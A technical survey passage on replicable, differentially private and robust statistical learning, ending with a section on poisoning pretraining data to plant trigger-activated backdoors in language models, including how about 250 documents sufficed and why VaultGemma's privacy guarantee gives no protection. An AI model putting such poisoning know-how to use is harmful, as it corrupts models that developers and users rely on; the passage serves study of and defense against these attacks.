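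Combining the conversions can turn a private algorithm with a fairly large δ into a replicable one, and then back into a private one with a far smaller δ. Bun and colleagues also use the conversions to protect people who each contribute many records, a setting where ordinary group privacy gives a weak guarantee.

### What "equivalent" means

These results don't imply that a replicable algorithm is private, or the reverse. The shifted-grid algorithm is replicable, but replacing one of its 10,000 tosses moves the output's range by 0.0001. The algorithm then has a 0.001 probability of giving an output that was impossible before, so δ must be at least 0.001, which is ten times 1/n. The mean with Laplace noise of scale 0.0002 is private, but it almost never gives the same output on two fresh samples, even with the same random bits.

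Moran and colleagues call two definitions of stability weakly equivalent if every class of functions that has a PAC learner stable under one definition also has one stable under the other. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") learner for a class is an algorithm that, given enough examples labelled by any function in the class, outputs a model with small true error with high probability. The two learners may be different algorithms, and one may need far more data than the other.

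Their definitions form two families. Both require the learner's output distribution to stay close to a reference distribution over models, but only one allows that reference distribution to depend on the population D.

| Reference distribution | Weakly equivalent definitions |
|---|---|
| The same for every D | Pure differential privacy; KL stability; Rényi stability; pure one-way perfect generalization |
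| May depend on D | Approximate differential privacy (δ > 0); KL stability; mutual-information stability; global stability; for countably many inputs, also TV-stability and replicability; for finitely many inputs, also one-way perfect generalization |

A class has a learner of the kind in the top row exactly when a model drawn from some fixed distribution fits any consistent sample of size m with a probability that shrinks no faster than a power of 1/m. One example is the class of functions that label a single input 1 and all others 0. A random model that labels each input 1 with probability 1/m fits any sample of size m from this class with probability at least about 1/(2.7m), even if there are infinitely many inputs. For m = 1,000, with probability 99%, a list of 12,500 such models contains at least one that fits. The list doesn't depend on the data, so the exponential mechanism can choose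 from it privately. With ε = 0.5, the chosen model makes at most 56 errors on the 1,000 records with probability about 98%.

The bottom row covers more classes, because some classes have an approximately private learner but no purely private one. The small allowance δ therefore changes which problems are solvable as well as how much data they need.

### Private learning and online learning

A class has an approximately private learner exactly when it is learnable online. In online learning, inputs arrive one at a time, perhaps chosen by an adversary, and there is no population or random sample. The learner predicts each label before seeing the correct one and tries to make few mistakes.

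The Littlestone dimension of a class is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on every learner while keeping the labels consistent with some function in the class. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (Alon, Livni and colleagues, 2018) defines it with a tree. Each node holds an input and has one branch for each of the two possible labels. The dimension is the depth of the largest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some function in the class. The adversary starts at the top and always follows the branch the learner didn't predict.

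A threshold function labels a number 1 if it is at least some value a, and 0 otherwise. With 1,023 possible inputs, an adversary can force ten mistakes by asking a learner to label the middle one, declaring the answer wrong, and repeating this with the half that remains undecided. On an infinite line the adversary can continue forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

Yet thresholds are easy to learn from random examples. One method uses the smallest example labelled 1 as the threshold. Its error exceeds 3% only if all 100 examples miss a region of probability at least 3%, which happens less than 5% of the time. The method isn't private, because it publishes one of the examples.

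**No private method works on an infinite line.** Alon and colleagues prove this for any learner, including one whose output isn't itself a threshold.

1. By Ramsey's theorem, which finds regular patterns in any large enough structure, there is a large set of inputs on which the learner's behaviour is simple. The probability that it labels an input 1 depends almost entirely on how many examples lie below that input.
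2. Take m examples from this set, with the lower half labelled 0 and the upper half labelled 1. An accurate learner must predict 1 with probability at most ⅓ somewhere on the left and at least ⅔ somewhere on the right. The probability therefore jumps by at least about 1/m at some example.
3. Move that example to any of k positions between its neighbours, and the jump moves with it. The resulting datasets differ in one record, so privacy requires similar output distributions, but the jump's location distinguishes them. Both can hold only if k is at most about 2^(m²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

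With infinitely many inputs, k can be arbitrarily large, which is a contradiction. With N inputs, by the same argument, m must be at least of order log* N, the number of times the logarithm must be applied, starting from N, to reach 1 or less.

This restriction is very weak in practice. For the 2⁶⁴ numbers that a computer can store in 64 bits, log* N is 5. Pure differential privacy requires more examples, on the order of log N, which is 64 here before constants. The impossibility result therefore depends on infinite precision and doesn't prevent useful private learning of thresholds on real machines.

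Alon and colleagues extend the result to other classes with a theorem from mathematical logic, which shows that any class with Littlestone dimension d contains a copy of the thresholds on about log d points. A class with infinite Littlestone dimension therefore contains threshold problems of every size, so no algorithm can learn it privately.

**Every online-learnable class has a private learner.** Bun, Livni and Moran (2020) proved this converse in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, using global stability. An online learner that makes at most d mistakes will make between 0 and d of them on a random sample, so some number i occurs with probability at least 1/(d + 1).

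If i = d, the learner must have identified the correct function by then, since otherwise an adversary could force another mistake. It therefore outputs the same function in at least a fraction 1/(d + 1) of runs, which is global stability. If i is smaller, the construction runs the learner on two samples. If the two output functions are often identical, the learner is already globally stable. Otherwise, the construction finds an input on which they differ, guesses its label at random, and adds the labeled input to the sample of the run that predicted the other label. The guess is right half the time, and when it is, that run has made one more mistake. Repeating this eventually brings the number of mistakes to d. A private selection step then picks an output that occurs often across many separate samples.

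Each round needs more data and succeeds less often, so the final η is about 2^(−2^d), ignoring constants. For d = 5, that is about one in four billion. *Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) points out that the upper and lower bounds on sample size in terms of d are very far apart, and that a finite class of |H| functions has a much simpler private learner that needs on the order of log |H| examples. The Littlestone dimension therefore determines whether private learning is possible, but it is a poor guide to how many examples are needed.

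The equivalence applies to functions with two possible labels. *On the Equivalence between Online and Private Learnability beyond Binary Classification* (Jung, Kim and Tewari, 2020) extends it to more than two labels, but for regression it proves only that private learnability implies online learnability. *Ramsey Theorems for Trees and a General 'Private Learning Implies Online Learning'* (2024) proves the same implication for functions that are undefined on some inputs, and leaves the converse open.

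### Four axioms for privacy

Differential privacy protects a record even from an attacker who knows all the others. Blanc, Pires and Pitassi show, in *Differential privacy from axioms*, that a weaker definition that might seem adequate for random samples allows no more tasks than differential privacy does if it satisfies four conditions. They consider any measure that assigns each algorithm a number, lower for more privacy, and call an algorithm private if its number is at most 1.

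1. **Preprocessing.** Reordering the records, or renaming the possible records before running the algorithm, doesn't increase the number.
2. **No blatant leaks.** A private algorithm's output doesn't let an adversary reconstruct 90% of a dataset whose records were hard to guess beforehand.
3. **Strong composition.** Running ℓ algorithms, each with number ε, is private as long as εℓ^c is at most 1, for some constant c < 1 and ignoring logarithms.
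4. **Linear scaling.** With k times as much data, for large enough k, some algorithm solves the same tasks with a number of order 1/k.

If an algorithm on m records is not TV-stable, its output distribution varies from sample to sample, so its output carries some information about the sample. If we run about m copies, each with a different random renaming of the possible records, the outputs together reveal nearly the whole dataset. The combination therefore isn't private, by the second axiom. Strong composition then implies that at least one copy has a privacy number of at least about m^(−c), and the preprocessing axiom implies the same for the original algorithm. Any algorithm with a smaller privacy number is therefore TV-stable.

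Linear scaling turns any private algorithm on n records into one on m = kn records with a privacy parameter of about 1/k. This is below m^(−c) once k exceeds n^(c/(1 − c)). For c = ½, the exponent in the composition theorem for differential privacy, k has to be about n and m about n². The new algorithm is TV-stable, and the conversions of Bun and colleagues then make it differentially private. If c were 1, no k would be large enough, so the argument requires the privacy parameter to grow more slowly under composition than it would by simple addition.

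Each axiom rules out some measures. For example, a measure that assigns 0 to every algorithm satisfies all of them except the ban on blatant leaks. Taking the square root of a measure that merely adds up under composition gives a measure that satisfies strong composition with c = ½ but violates linear scaling.

The theorem is a good reason not to expect a weaker definition to make new statistical tasks possible. A weaker definition could still reduce the amount of data needed, which matters because a study that is feasible with n records may be infeasible with n². The theorem also doesn't apply to several average-case definitions of privacy, because their guarantees combine only additively.

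### When computing time matters

The equivalences concern how much data an algorithm needs. Converting a replicable algorithm into a private one is fast, but the reverse conversion relies on correlated sampling, which can take exponential time. Bun and colleagues show that in some cases no fast alternative exists if certain standard encryption schemes are secure.

In these schemes, anyone with the public key can encrypt a bit and turn an existing encryption into a fresh random encryption of the same bit. The dataset consists of random encryptions of one unknown bit, and the task is to output any encryption of that bit. A private algorithm can essentially pick a random record and re-encrypt it.

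An efficient replicable algorithm would break the encryption. An attacker could encrypt many 0s, run the algorithm, and note its output, then do the same for 1s. To decrypt an unknown message, the attacker would re-encrypt it many times, run the algorithm with the same random bits, and check which of the two outputs appears.

Some cryptographic assumption is necessary for such a gap, because correlated sampling would always be fast if one-way functions didn't exist. It is not known whether one-way functions alone are enough.

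The encryption task is artificial, and a 2026 result suggests that the gap is smaller for ordinary learning problems. A parity function labels a string of bits by whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of 1s. Efficient private learners for parities exist, but no efficient algorithm can learn them from statistical queries alone. Before the 2026 result, every known efficient replicable learner either solved a task that statistical queries could also solve or worked only for a restricted set of distributions. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, 2026) gives an efficient replicable learner for parities under every distribution.

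The usual way to learn a parity is to solve a system of linear equations, one for each example. If every string is equally likely, enough examples determine a unique solution, so two runs agree. Under other distributions, rare strings can make two runs disagree. For example, one string might appear with probability only 1/m but give an equation that the other strings don't imply. A sample of size m contains that string about 63% of the time, so nearly half the time one of two samples contains it and the other doesn't.

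Noivirt and colleagues split the examples into groups and count how many groups support each candidate set of equations. Each candidate's count differs by at most about √m between two samples. The algorithm keeps the candidates whose counts exceed a random threshold. It uses r to draw this threshold from a range much wider than √m, so, as with the shifted grid, the threshold rarely falls between a candidate's two counts. Both runs then use r to choose the same solution from those that remain.

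### Replicating many results at once

Suppose a study has k parts, each with a 0.01-replicable algorithm that needs n records. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one part fails to replicate grows roughly in proportion to k. Keeping that chance at 1% requires making each part k times less likely to fail, which multiplies the data by k². Converting to private algorithms and back needs about n²k records instead. Bun and colleagues asked whether nk would be enough.

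*Replicable Composition* (Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues, 2026) proves that nk records are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if all k problems are fixed in advance. For n = 1,000 and k = 100, nk is 100,000 records, compared with 10 million for nk² and 100 million for n²k, before constants and logarithms. The method makes each algorithm perfectly generalizing with parameter εᵢ and combines them, for a total parameter of about √(Σεᵢ²) instead of Σεᵢ. It then uses correlated sampling once to choose all k outputs together, so that failures tend to coincide.

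If each problem depends on earlier answers, the algorithm has to fix its output for one problem before it receives the next, so it can't coordinate failures across problems. Banihashem and colleagues prove that it then needs on the order of nk² records. Differential privacy avoids this increase because its advanced composition theorem also covers adaptive choices. An analyst who explores data step by step therefore needs many more records for exact replication than for privacy.

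### Allowing small differences

Because replicability is equivalent to privacy for countably many inputs, thresholds on an infinite set of numbers have no replicable learner. Replicability therefore seems too strict a requirement, since two thresholds that differ slightly give the same label to almost every input. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2026) studies three weaker conditions.

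- **Pointwise replicability:** for any fixed input, two runs give the same prediction with probability at least 1 − ρ.
- **Approximate replicability:** with probability at least 1 − ρ, the two models agree on all but a fraction γ of the population.
- **Semi-replicability:** two runs must still output identical models, but they can share a set of unlabelled examples as well as random bits.

Under all three, every ordinarily learnable class is learnable again. The amount of data needed depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With ρ and γ constant and logarithmic factors omitted, pointwise and approximate replicability need about d/α² + 1/α⁴ examples to come within α of the best error in the class. Semi-replicability needs about d²/α² labelled examples and d/α shared ones. For d = 100 and α = 0.1, pointwise and approximate replicability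 need about 20,000 examples, while semi-replicability needs about a million labelled examples and 1,000 shared ones. Learning without any replicability condition takes about 10,000 examples.

Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee even approximate replicability, because replicability has to hold for noisy labels too, and with noisy labels two very different models can be equally good. Hopkins and colleagues show that all three conditions still require at least one shared random bit. For any class with a VC dimension of at least 2, an accurate learner without shared bits can't reliably produce models from two fresh samples that agree on even half the population.

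### Agreement without coordination

Developers usually train models separately, using standard methods and different random bits. In *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) bound the disagreement between two such models, f₁ and f₂, when their predictions are numbers. They define disagreement as the average of (f₁(x) − f₂(x))² over the population.

For any numbers a and b, (a − b)² = 2a² + 2b² − 4((a + b)/2)². Setting a and b equal to the two models' errors on a record and averaging over the population gives

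disagreement = 2[MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 MSE(f̄)],

where MSE is the mean squared error and f̄ is the average of the two models. Two models can therefore disagree substantially only if averaging them would substantially reduce the error. Nobody has to build the average, which serves only as a reference point in the proof.

The average of two neural networks of size n is itself a network of size 2n. Let R(n) be the lowest error of any network of size n. If both models achieve R(n), their disagreement is at most 4[R(n) − R(2n)]. For example, if doubling the size reduces the best error only from 0.100 to 0.098, the disagreement is at most 0.008, which still allows a noticeable root-mean-square difference of up to 0.09 between the predictions.

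Similar bounds hold for regression trees and for stacking, which combines the predictions of k separately trained models. For gradient boosting, which builds a model by repeatedly correcting its remaining errors, disagreement falls as 1/k, where k is the number of rounds. A developer can estimate the bound for stacking by doubling k and measuring how much the error on held-out data falls.

These results don't contradict the need for shared bits, because they concern approximate agreement between numbers. Two models that predict 0.499 and 0.501 agree closely, but a rule that approves every case above 0.5 turns their predictions into opposite decisions. Close agreement also doesn't imply accuracy. If only one base model in a million is any good, stacking 100 of them will usually give results as poor as stacking 200, so separately trained stacks will usually agree closely but predict poorly.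 The neural network bound also requires both networks to be close to the best of their size, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

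## Estimators that survive corrupted records, and their link to privacy

Replicability compares two uncorrupted samples from the same population, whereas robust statistics, which John Tukey and Peter Huber began to develop in the 1960s, considers a single sample that an adversary then corrupts. The adversary sees all n records and can replace up to ηn of them with any values, where η is the corruption fraction. An estimator is robust to η with error α if, with high probability over the original sample, its estimate stays within α of the true value whatever the adversary does.

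### Mean and median

The numbers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 have a mean of 6 and a median of 6. Changing the 8 to 1,000 raises the mean to 204.4 but leaves the median at 6. If the 4 also becomes 1,000, the median rises only to 7. An adversary who replaces three of the five numbers controls a majority and can set the median to any value.

Replacing ηn records moves the median at most ηn places along the sorted list of honest records. If the honest records come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and η = 0.05, the median can move from about the 50th percentile to the 55th, a distance of 0.126. More data doesn't reduce this bias, and no other estimator can avoid it, because two such normal distributions with means 0.25 apart have a total variation distance of only about 0.10. By changing about 5% of the records, an adversary can make a sample from either one look like a sample from an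 equal mixture of the two. Any estimate is then at least 0.125 from one of the two means.

With d measurements per record, taking the median of each measurement separately can give an error of 0.126√d, or 1.26 for d = 100. The Tukey median avoids this growth. Every plane through a point has some share of the records on each side, and the Tukey median is the point that makes the smallest such share as large as possible. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) uses it as the robust estimator for the mean of a normal distribution. For η up to 0.05, its error is at most 7η plus a sampling term of order √(d/n), but computing it is very slow when d is large.

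### How robustness differs from privacy

Robustness and differential privacy both limit how much changed records can affect an output, but they cover different datasets and different numbers of changes. Robustness assumes that the honest records come from a well-behaved distribution, and it often allows an adversary to change a constant fraction of them. Privacy must hold for every dataset, however unlikely, but its guarantee is strong only for up to about 1/ε changes. Privacy also requires the output distributions to be similar, whereas robustness only requires the outputs to be close.

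The median is robust but not private. In the list 0, 0, 0, 1,000, 1,000, replacing one 0 with 1,000 moves the median from 0 to 1,000. Robust statistics can ignore this list because it is very unlikely to come from a normal distribution with a small standard deviation, but a privacy guarantee has to cover it. Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker (2021), in *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations*, add that privacy has to hide changes to ordinary records as well as outliers. In the list 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, replacing the 6 with an 8 moves the median from 6 to 7. This hardly affects the median's accuracy, but an observer who knows the other four numbers can tell that the fifth has changed.

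A private estimator can still be sensitive to corrupted records. Suppose 10,000 records can lie between −1,000 and 1,000 but are all close to 0. Replacing one record moves the mean by at most 0.2, so adding Laplace noise with a scale of 0.2 gives ε = 1, and the noise is smaller than 0.6 in magnitude 95% of the time. An adversary who sets 500 records to 1,000 moves the mean by about 50.

### From privacy to robustness

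Private estimators nevertheless have some robustness, and group privacy determines how much. Let A be ε-differentially private, and let W be the set of answers that are more than α from the true value. Suppose A's answer on an honest sample S falls in W with probability at most β. If S′ is the sample after the adversary has replaced ηn records, group privacy gives

Pr[A(S′) ∈ W] ≤ e^(εηn) Pr[A(S) ∈ W].

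Averaging over uncorrupted samples S shows that A fails on corrupted data with probability at most e^(εηn)β. The inequality holds for each S separately, so the adversary may choose the replacements after seeing all of S, but not after seeing A's random bits.

With ε = 1 and β = 0.01, the bound is 20% for three corrupted records and 55% for four. For five it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. With β = e^(−200), the bound for 100 corrupted records is e^(−100), and even for 195 it is below 1%. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, conclude that a private algorithm tolerates a corruption fraction of about log(1/β)/(εn). To withstand 5% corruption in 10,000 records at ε = 1, β has to be below e^(−500). So the theorem gives useful robustness only to extremely reliable private algorithms. (Others may still be robust for reasons that have nothing to do with privacy.)

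Running an algorithm several times and taking the median answer, the usual way to make it more reliable, doesn't increase the ratio log(1/β)/ε. If each run fails with probability 0.01, the median of t runs fails with probability β of at most about 0.2^t, so log(1/β) grows in proportion to t. But t runs on the same data also multiply ε by t.

Approximate privacy creates another limit, since group privacy also multiplies δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the additive term alone exceeds 1 at 15 corrupted records, however small β is. Robustness to a constant fraction of corrupted records therefore requires δ to be exponentially small in n, far smaller than the usual choices.

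The best private estimators often meet the requirement on β. For the mean of a normal distribution, the most accurate ones need on the order of log(1/β)/(αε) additional records to reach a failure probability of β. If n is a constant multiple of this, the tolerated fraction log(1/β)/(εn) is about α. Since corrupting a fraction η of the records forces an error of order η on any estimator, an estimator with error α could not tolerate much more corruption than this.

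### Hard problems carry over

The theorem also implies that if no fast algorithm can solve a problem robustly, no fast private algorithm can solve it with very high reliability.

Georgiev and Hopkins apply this to estimating a mean vector with d entries, only s of them nonzero. Without privacy or robustness, on the order of s log d records suffice. For s = 100 and d = 10,000, that is about 920, leaving out constants and the required accuracy. Under a variant of the planted clique conjecture, a standard assumption about hard problems on random networks, fast robust algorithms need on the order of s² records, which is 10,000 in this example. They show that fast private algorithms with a sufficiently small β need about as many records as the fast robust ones.

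Which of the paper's algorithms inherit robustness depends on how their sample size varies with β. Ignoring other factors, a simple algorithm needs s² log(1/β) records, and a slower polynomial-time one needs s² + log(1/β). With s = 100 and log(1/β) = 100, the first needs a million records and the second needs 10,100. The theorem shows that the second algorithm tolerates a nearly constant fraction of corrupted records, but it gives no useful guarantee for the first.

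Parity functions, which have efficient private learners, are another example. For strings of d bits, the known efficient learner needs d log(1/β)/(εα) examples, while an exponential-time learner needs only (d + log(1/β))/(εα). An efficient private learner that needed only a constant times log(1/β)/(εα) examples would tolerate a fraction of wrong labels proportional to α. That would solve an NP-hard problem, so no such learner exists unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

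*Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) uses the same reasoning for people who each contribute a batch of records. In the robust version of the problem, the adversary replaces whole batches. If a private algorithm fails with probability about e^(−k), where k is the number of possible outcomes, group privacy makes it robust to the corruption of a fraction of about k/(εn) of the n people. For k = 100, n = 10,000 and ε = 1, that is 1% of them. If known limits on statistical-query algorithms for robust estimation hold for all fast algorithms, they also predict how many people a fast private algorithm needs. This prediction matches the number that the paper's own algorithm needs, including a factor of √log(1/η).

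### From robustness to privacy

Dwork and Lei wrote in 2009 that robust estimators are "an excellent starting point" for private ones. Their method, propose-test-release, first proposes a bound on how far changing one record could move the estimate. It then privately tests whether the dataset is far from every dataset that breaks the bound. If the test passes, it releases the estimate with noise scaled to the bound; otherwise it releases nothing. The method works with any robust estimator, but Asi and colleagues note that its error is larger than necessary by a factor of about 1/ε, which is ten for ε = 0.1.

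Later researchers found better private estimators by adapting particular robust ones. Kothari and colleagues gave a more general method, which requires the robust estimator to assign weights to the records as evidence that its answer is sound. Ignoring constants and other parameters, the method needs about d⁸ records for a normal distribution in d dimensions, although only about d² are necessary. For d = 10, that is 100 million records instead of 100.

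*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that relies only on the estimator's robustness. Asi and colleagues found the method independently. Let T be a deterministic robust estimator.

1. For each candidate answer t, find the smallest number of records in S that would have to change for T's answer to come within a small distance α₀ of t. This number is the candidate's score.
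2. Use the exponential mechanism to choose a candidate with probability proportional to e^(−ε·score/2).

**One record changes a score by at most one.** Suppose t has score k on S, so that some dataset S″ differs from S in k records and T(S″) is close to t. If S′ differs from S in one record, then S″ differs from S′ in at most k + 1 records, so the score of t on S′ is at most k + 1. Exchanging S and S′ shows that it is at least k − 1. The method is therefore ε-differentially private for every dataset and every T, and only its accuracy depends on T being robust.

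In the earlier example, the median of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 is 6. If only whole numbers from 0 to 100 are possible answers and α₀ = 0, then 6 has a score of 0, 5 and 7 have a score of 1, and 4 and 8 have a score of 2. The other 96 numbers all have a score of 3, because three replacements can put the median anywhere. With ε = 1, each of these 96 has only 22% of the weight of the correct answer, but together they have 88% of the total probability, so the output is nearly useless. If each of the five original numbers appears 101 times instead, the scores of 5 and 7 rise to 51 and those of the 96 distant numbers to 253. Even with ε = 0.1, the method then returns 6 with probability 86%, and 5 or 7 nearly all the rest of the time.

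**The volume condition.** The distant answers must be unlikely in total, even though there are many more of them. Let α(η) be T's error when a fraction η of the records is corrupt, and let η₀ be the fraction at which this error equals the target accuracy α₀. If t has score ηn, some dataset with ηn changed records gives an answer within α₀ of t. By robustness, that answer is within α(η) of the true value. So t is within α₀ + α(η) of the true value, which is at most 2α(η) when η ≥ η₀.

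In d dimensions, the ball of radius 2α(η) has (2α(η)/α₀)^d times the volume of the ball of radius α₀ around T(S), where every candidate has score 0. The penalty e^(−εηn/2) has to outweigh this ratio. Leaving out a smaller logarithmic term, the requirement is

n ≥ 2[d ln(2α(η)/α₀) + ln(1/β)]/(εη)

for every η from η₀ to 1. The more slowly T's error grows with corruption, the fewer records the private version needs.

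At η = 1 the adversary controls every record, so α(1) is finite only if the answers lie in a known range. Asi and colleagues' guarantee requires that answers lie within R of zero and that T withstand 2[d ln(R/α₀ + 1) + ln(1/β)]/ε corrupted records. The private error is then at most four times T's error, with probability at least 1 − 2β. For R = 100, α₀ = β = 0.01 and ε = 1, estimating a single number requires T to withstand 28 corrupted records. In a sample of 10,000 from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, replacing 28 records moves the median by about 0.007, less than its sampling error of about 0.0125. But for d = 100, T has to withstand about 1,850. The Tukey median's guarantee holds only up to 5% corruption, so the method needs at least 37,000 records.

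With approximate privacy, the method doesn't need a known range. It excludes candidates with high scores and returns no answer if the dataset looks too unlike an uncorrupted sample. In the version by Hopkins and colleagues, T must be stable near every dataset on which it gives an answer, because privacy now also depends on T's robustness.

For the mean of a normal distribution with known covariance, the method needs on the order of

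d/α² + d/(αε) + d log(R)/ε

records, provided β is no smaller than about e^(−d). The first term is the cost without privacy. For d = 100, α = 0.1 and R = 1,000, the three terms are 10,000, 1,000 and 690 at ε = 1, so privacy adds about 17%. At ε = 0.1 they are 10,000, 10,000 and 6,900. No pure private estimator can do better by more than a constant factor.

### When the method is fast

A fast robust estimator doesn't automatically give a fast private one. Computing a single score seems to require searching over all possible changes to the dataset, and sampling from the resulting distribution can be hard even when the scores are known.

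Hopkins and colleagues overcome both problems with the sum-of-squares method, which replaces a hard search with a convex optimization problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. It gives an approximate score that one record still changes by at most one. They prove that the whole procedure runs in polynomial time under four conditions:

- The possible answers form a bounded convex set.
- A fast algorithm can compute any candidate's score very accurately.
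- For each number k, the candidates with a score of at most k form a convex set.
- A fast algorithm can find a small ball of candidates whose scores are all close to the lowest.

The algorithm can then estimate the volume of each of these convex sets, choose one with the appropriate probability, and draw a random point from it. The approximate score must also preserve the robust estimator's accuracy guarantee, and Hopkins and colleagues prove that it does for the mean and covariance of a normal distribution. Learning both takes on the order of d² records, compared with d^3.5 for the best earlier fast estimator that was both private and robust. For d = 10, d² is 100 and d^3.5 is about 3,200, ignoring other factors. The new estimators are also robust, and their failure probability can be as low as e^(−d) without requiring more records.

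### Which problems the equivalence covers

Together, the two reductions come close to an equivalence between privacy and robustness. For estimating a single number in a known range, Asi and colleagues prove that the smallest possible error of an ε-differentially private estimator is within a constant factor of the smallest possible error when a fraction of about log(n)/(εn) of the records is corrupted. For n = 10,000 and ε = 1, that is about nine records, ignoring constant factors. The private and robust estimators can have different failure probabilities, though both probabilities shrink like powers of 1/n. The theorem also assumes that ε is well above log(n)/n and that sampling error doesn't vanish faster than some power of 1/n.

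As with replicability, the theorem doesn't make any particular robust estimator private, because it compares only the best estimators of each kind.

For d numbers, the two smallest errors can differ by a factor of about d. The reductions still give nearly optimal private estimators for several high-dimensional problems, including means, covariances and linear regression. For others, the volume condition overstates the sample size needed. For example, when estimating every entry of the mean of a normal distribution to within α, the general argument gives a sample-size term of d/(αε). Hopkins and colleagues replace it with d^(2/3)/(αε^(2/3)) + √d/(αε), because corruption can't push all the entries far off at once and the plausible answers fill much less volume than the general argument assumes. For d = 10,000 and ε = 1, the term falls from 10,000/α to about 560/α, although the range term d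 log(R)/ε remains.

All these results concern estimating a fixed set of parameters from independent draws, and they are of little use for large models. With a million parameters and the same R, α₀, β and ε as before, the robust estimator would have to withstand 18 million corrupted records. A neural network also usually has no single true parameter vector to estimate.

### Bayesian estimation

In Bayesian estimation, the unknown parameter is a random draw from a known prior distribution. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses both reductions to study how privacy affects such estimates. If the prior is a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the n records have standard deviation 1, the best estimate without privacy is the sum of the records divided by n + 1/σ². For 100 records and σ =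 0.1, this is half the ordinary mean.

Chen and colleagues aim to estimate the mean of the actual records rather than the true mean. These two means differ by about √(d/n), which is as large as the unavoidable error of the best Bayesian estimate, so a private estimator that approximated the true mean would not be good enough. For the reduction, they need a robust estimator that recovers, from a corrupted dataset, the mean of the records before the corruption. The mean is the standard example of a statistic that isn't robust, but the estimator doesn't have to average the corrupted records to recover it.

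Up to constants and logarithmic factors, privacy then adds an error of d/(εn) if computing time is unlimited. Their polynomial-time algorithm adds a further d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2)n^(3/4)). For d = 100, n = 10,000 and ε = 1, these terms are 0.01 and 0.032, and the unavoidable error is about 0.1. Privacy therefore adds relatively little error in either case, but about four times as much with the polynomial-time algorithm. Chen and colleagues find a similar gap for linear regression.

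They also give evidence that no fast algorithm can close the gap. A fast algorithm that recovered the honest mean more accurately could also detect a small group of records whose average is shifted in an unknown direction, a problem that appears to be hard. Georgiev and Hopkins's theorem extends this limit to private estimators. The evidence rules out only methods based on low-degree polynomials of the data, although the failure of such methods has usually predicted that a problem is hard for all fast algorithms. The limit is also tight only when the failure probability is about e^(−d). A fast private estimator that fails 1% of the time might do better, and so might one with approximate privacy, for which the reduction no longer works.

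## Poisoned training data in neural networks

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training records so that the trained model misbehaves. In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor. Language models are especially vulnerable because developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

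### A fixed number of documents

Earlier experiments on poisoning during pretraining, the first stage of training on general text, assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is hundreds of millions of tokens, so the attack seemed to become less practical as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and their datasets had between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. Each dataset included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens,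 or 0.00016% of the largest dataset.

Model size and dataset size grew together in half of these runs. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution. But Souly and colleagues got similar results when they trained the two smaller models on half or double the usual amount of data. When they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the attack. These were simple backdoors, and further clean training slowly weakened one of them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors from pretraining can survive clean post-training in models with up to 4 billion parameters, and that the attacks succeeded more often in larger models.

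The experiments also put a lower limit on uniform stability (γ). Let the loss be 1 if a model writes gibberish after the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. If changing 250 records one at a time raises the expected loss from about 0 to about 1, at least one of those changes must raise it by at least about 1/250. So γ is at least about 0.004, however large the dataset is. In regularized convex learning with a fixed penalty, by contrast, twenty times as much data cuts the upper bound on γ to a twentieth.

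A guarantee against corruption of a fixed fraction η of the training data would cover more documents as the dataset grew, and even η = 0.001% would be more than enough for the largest of these models. No such guarantee exists for ordinary neural network training. Differential privacy gives a guarantee for k changed records that doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. If the number of documents an attacker needs is also constant, a guarantee that covers that number is enough at any scale.

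### What group privacy gives for 250 documents

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, is a useful test case because differential privacy covers all of its pretraining. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens. Two datasets count as neighbours here if one is a copy of the other with a single sequence blanked out.

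Suppose an attacker controls 250 sequences, and compare the resulting model with one trained with those sequences blanked out. By group privacy, the attack can multiply the probability of any behaviour by at most

e^(250 × 2) = e^500 ≈ 10^217,

plus an additive term. A behaviour with a probability of one in 10^217 without the poison could therefore be certain with it. The additive term exceeds 1 at just 13 sequences. The bound rules nothing out.

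The guarantee is weaker still for documents that span more than one sequence. The poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them fill at least 410 sequences, and the factor becomes e^820. VaultGemma's data pipeline can also sample the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record.

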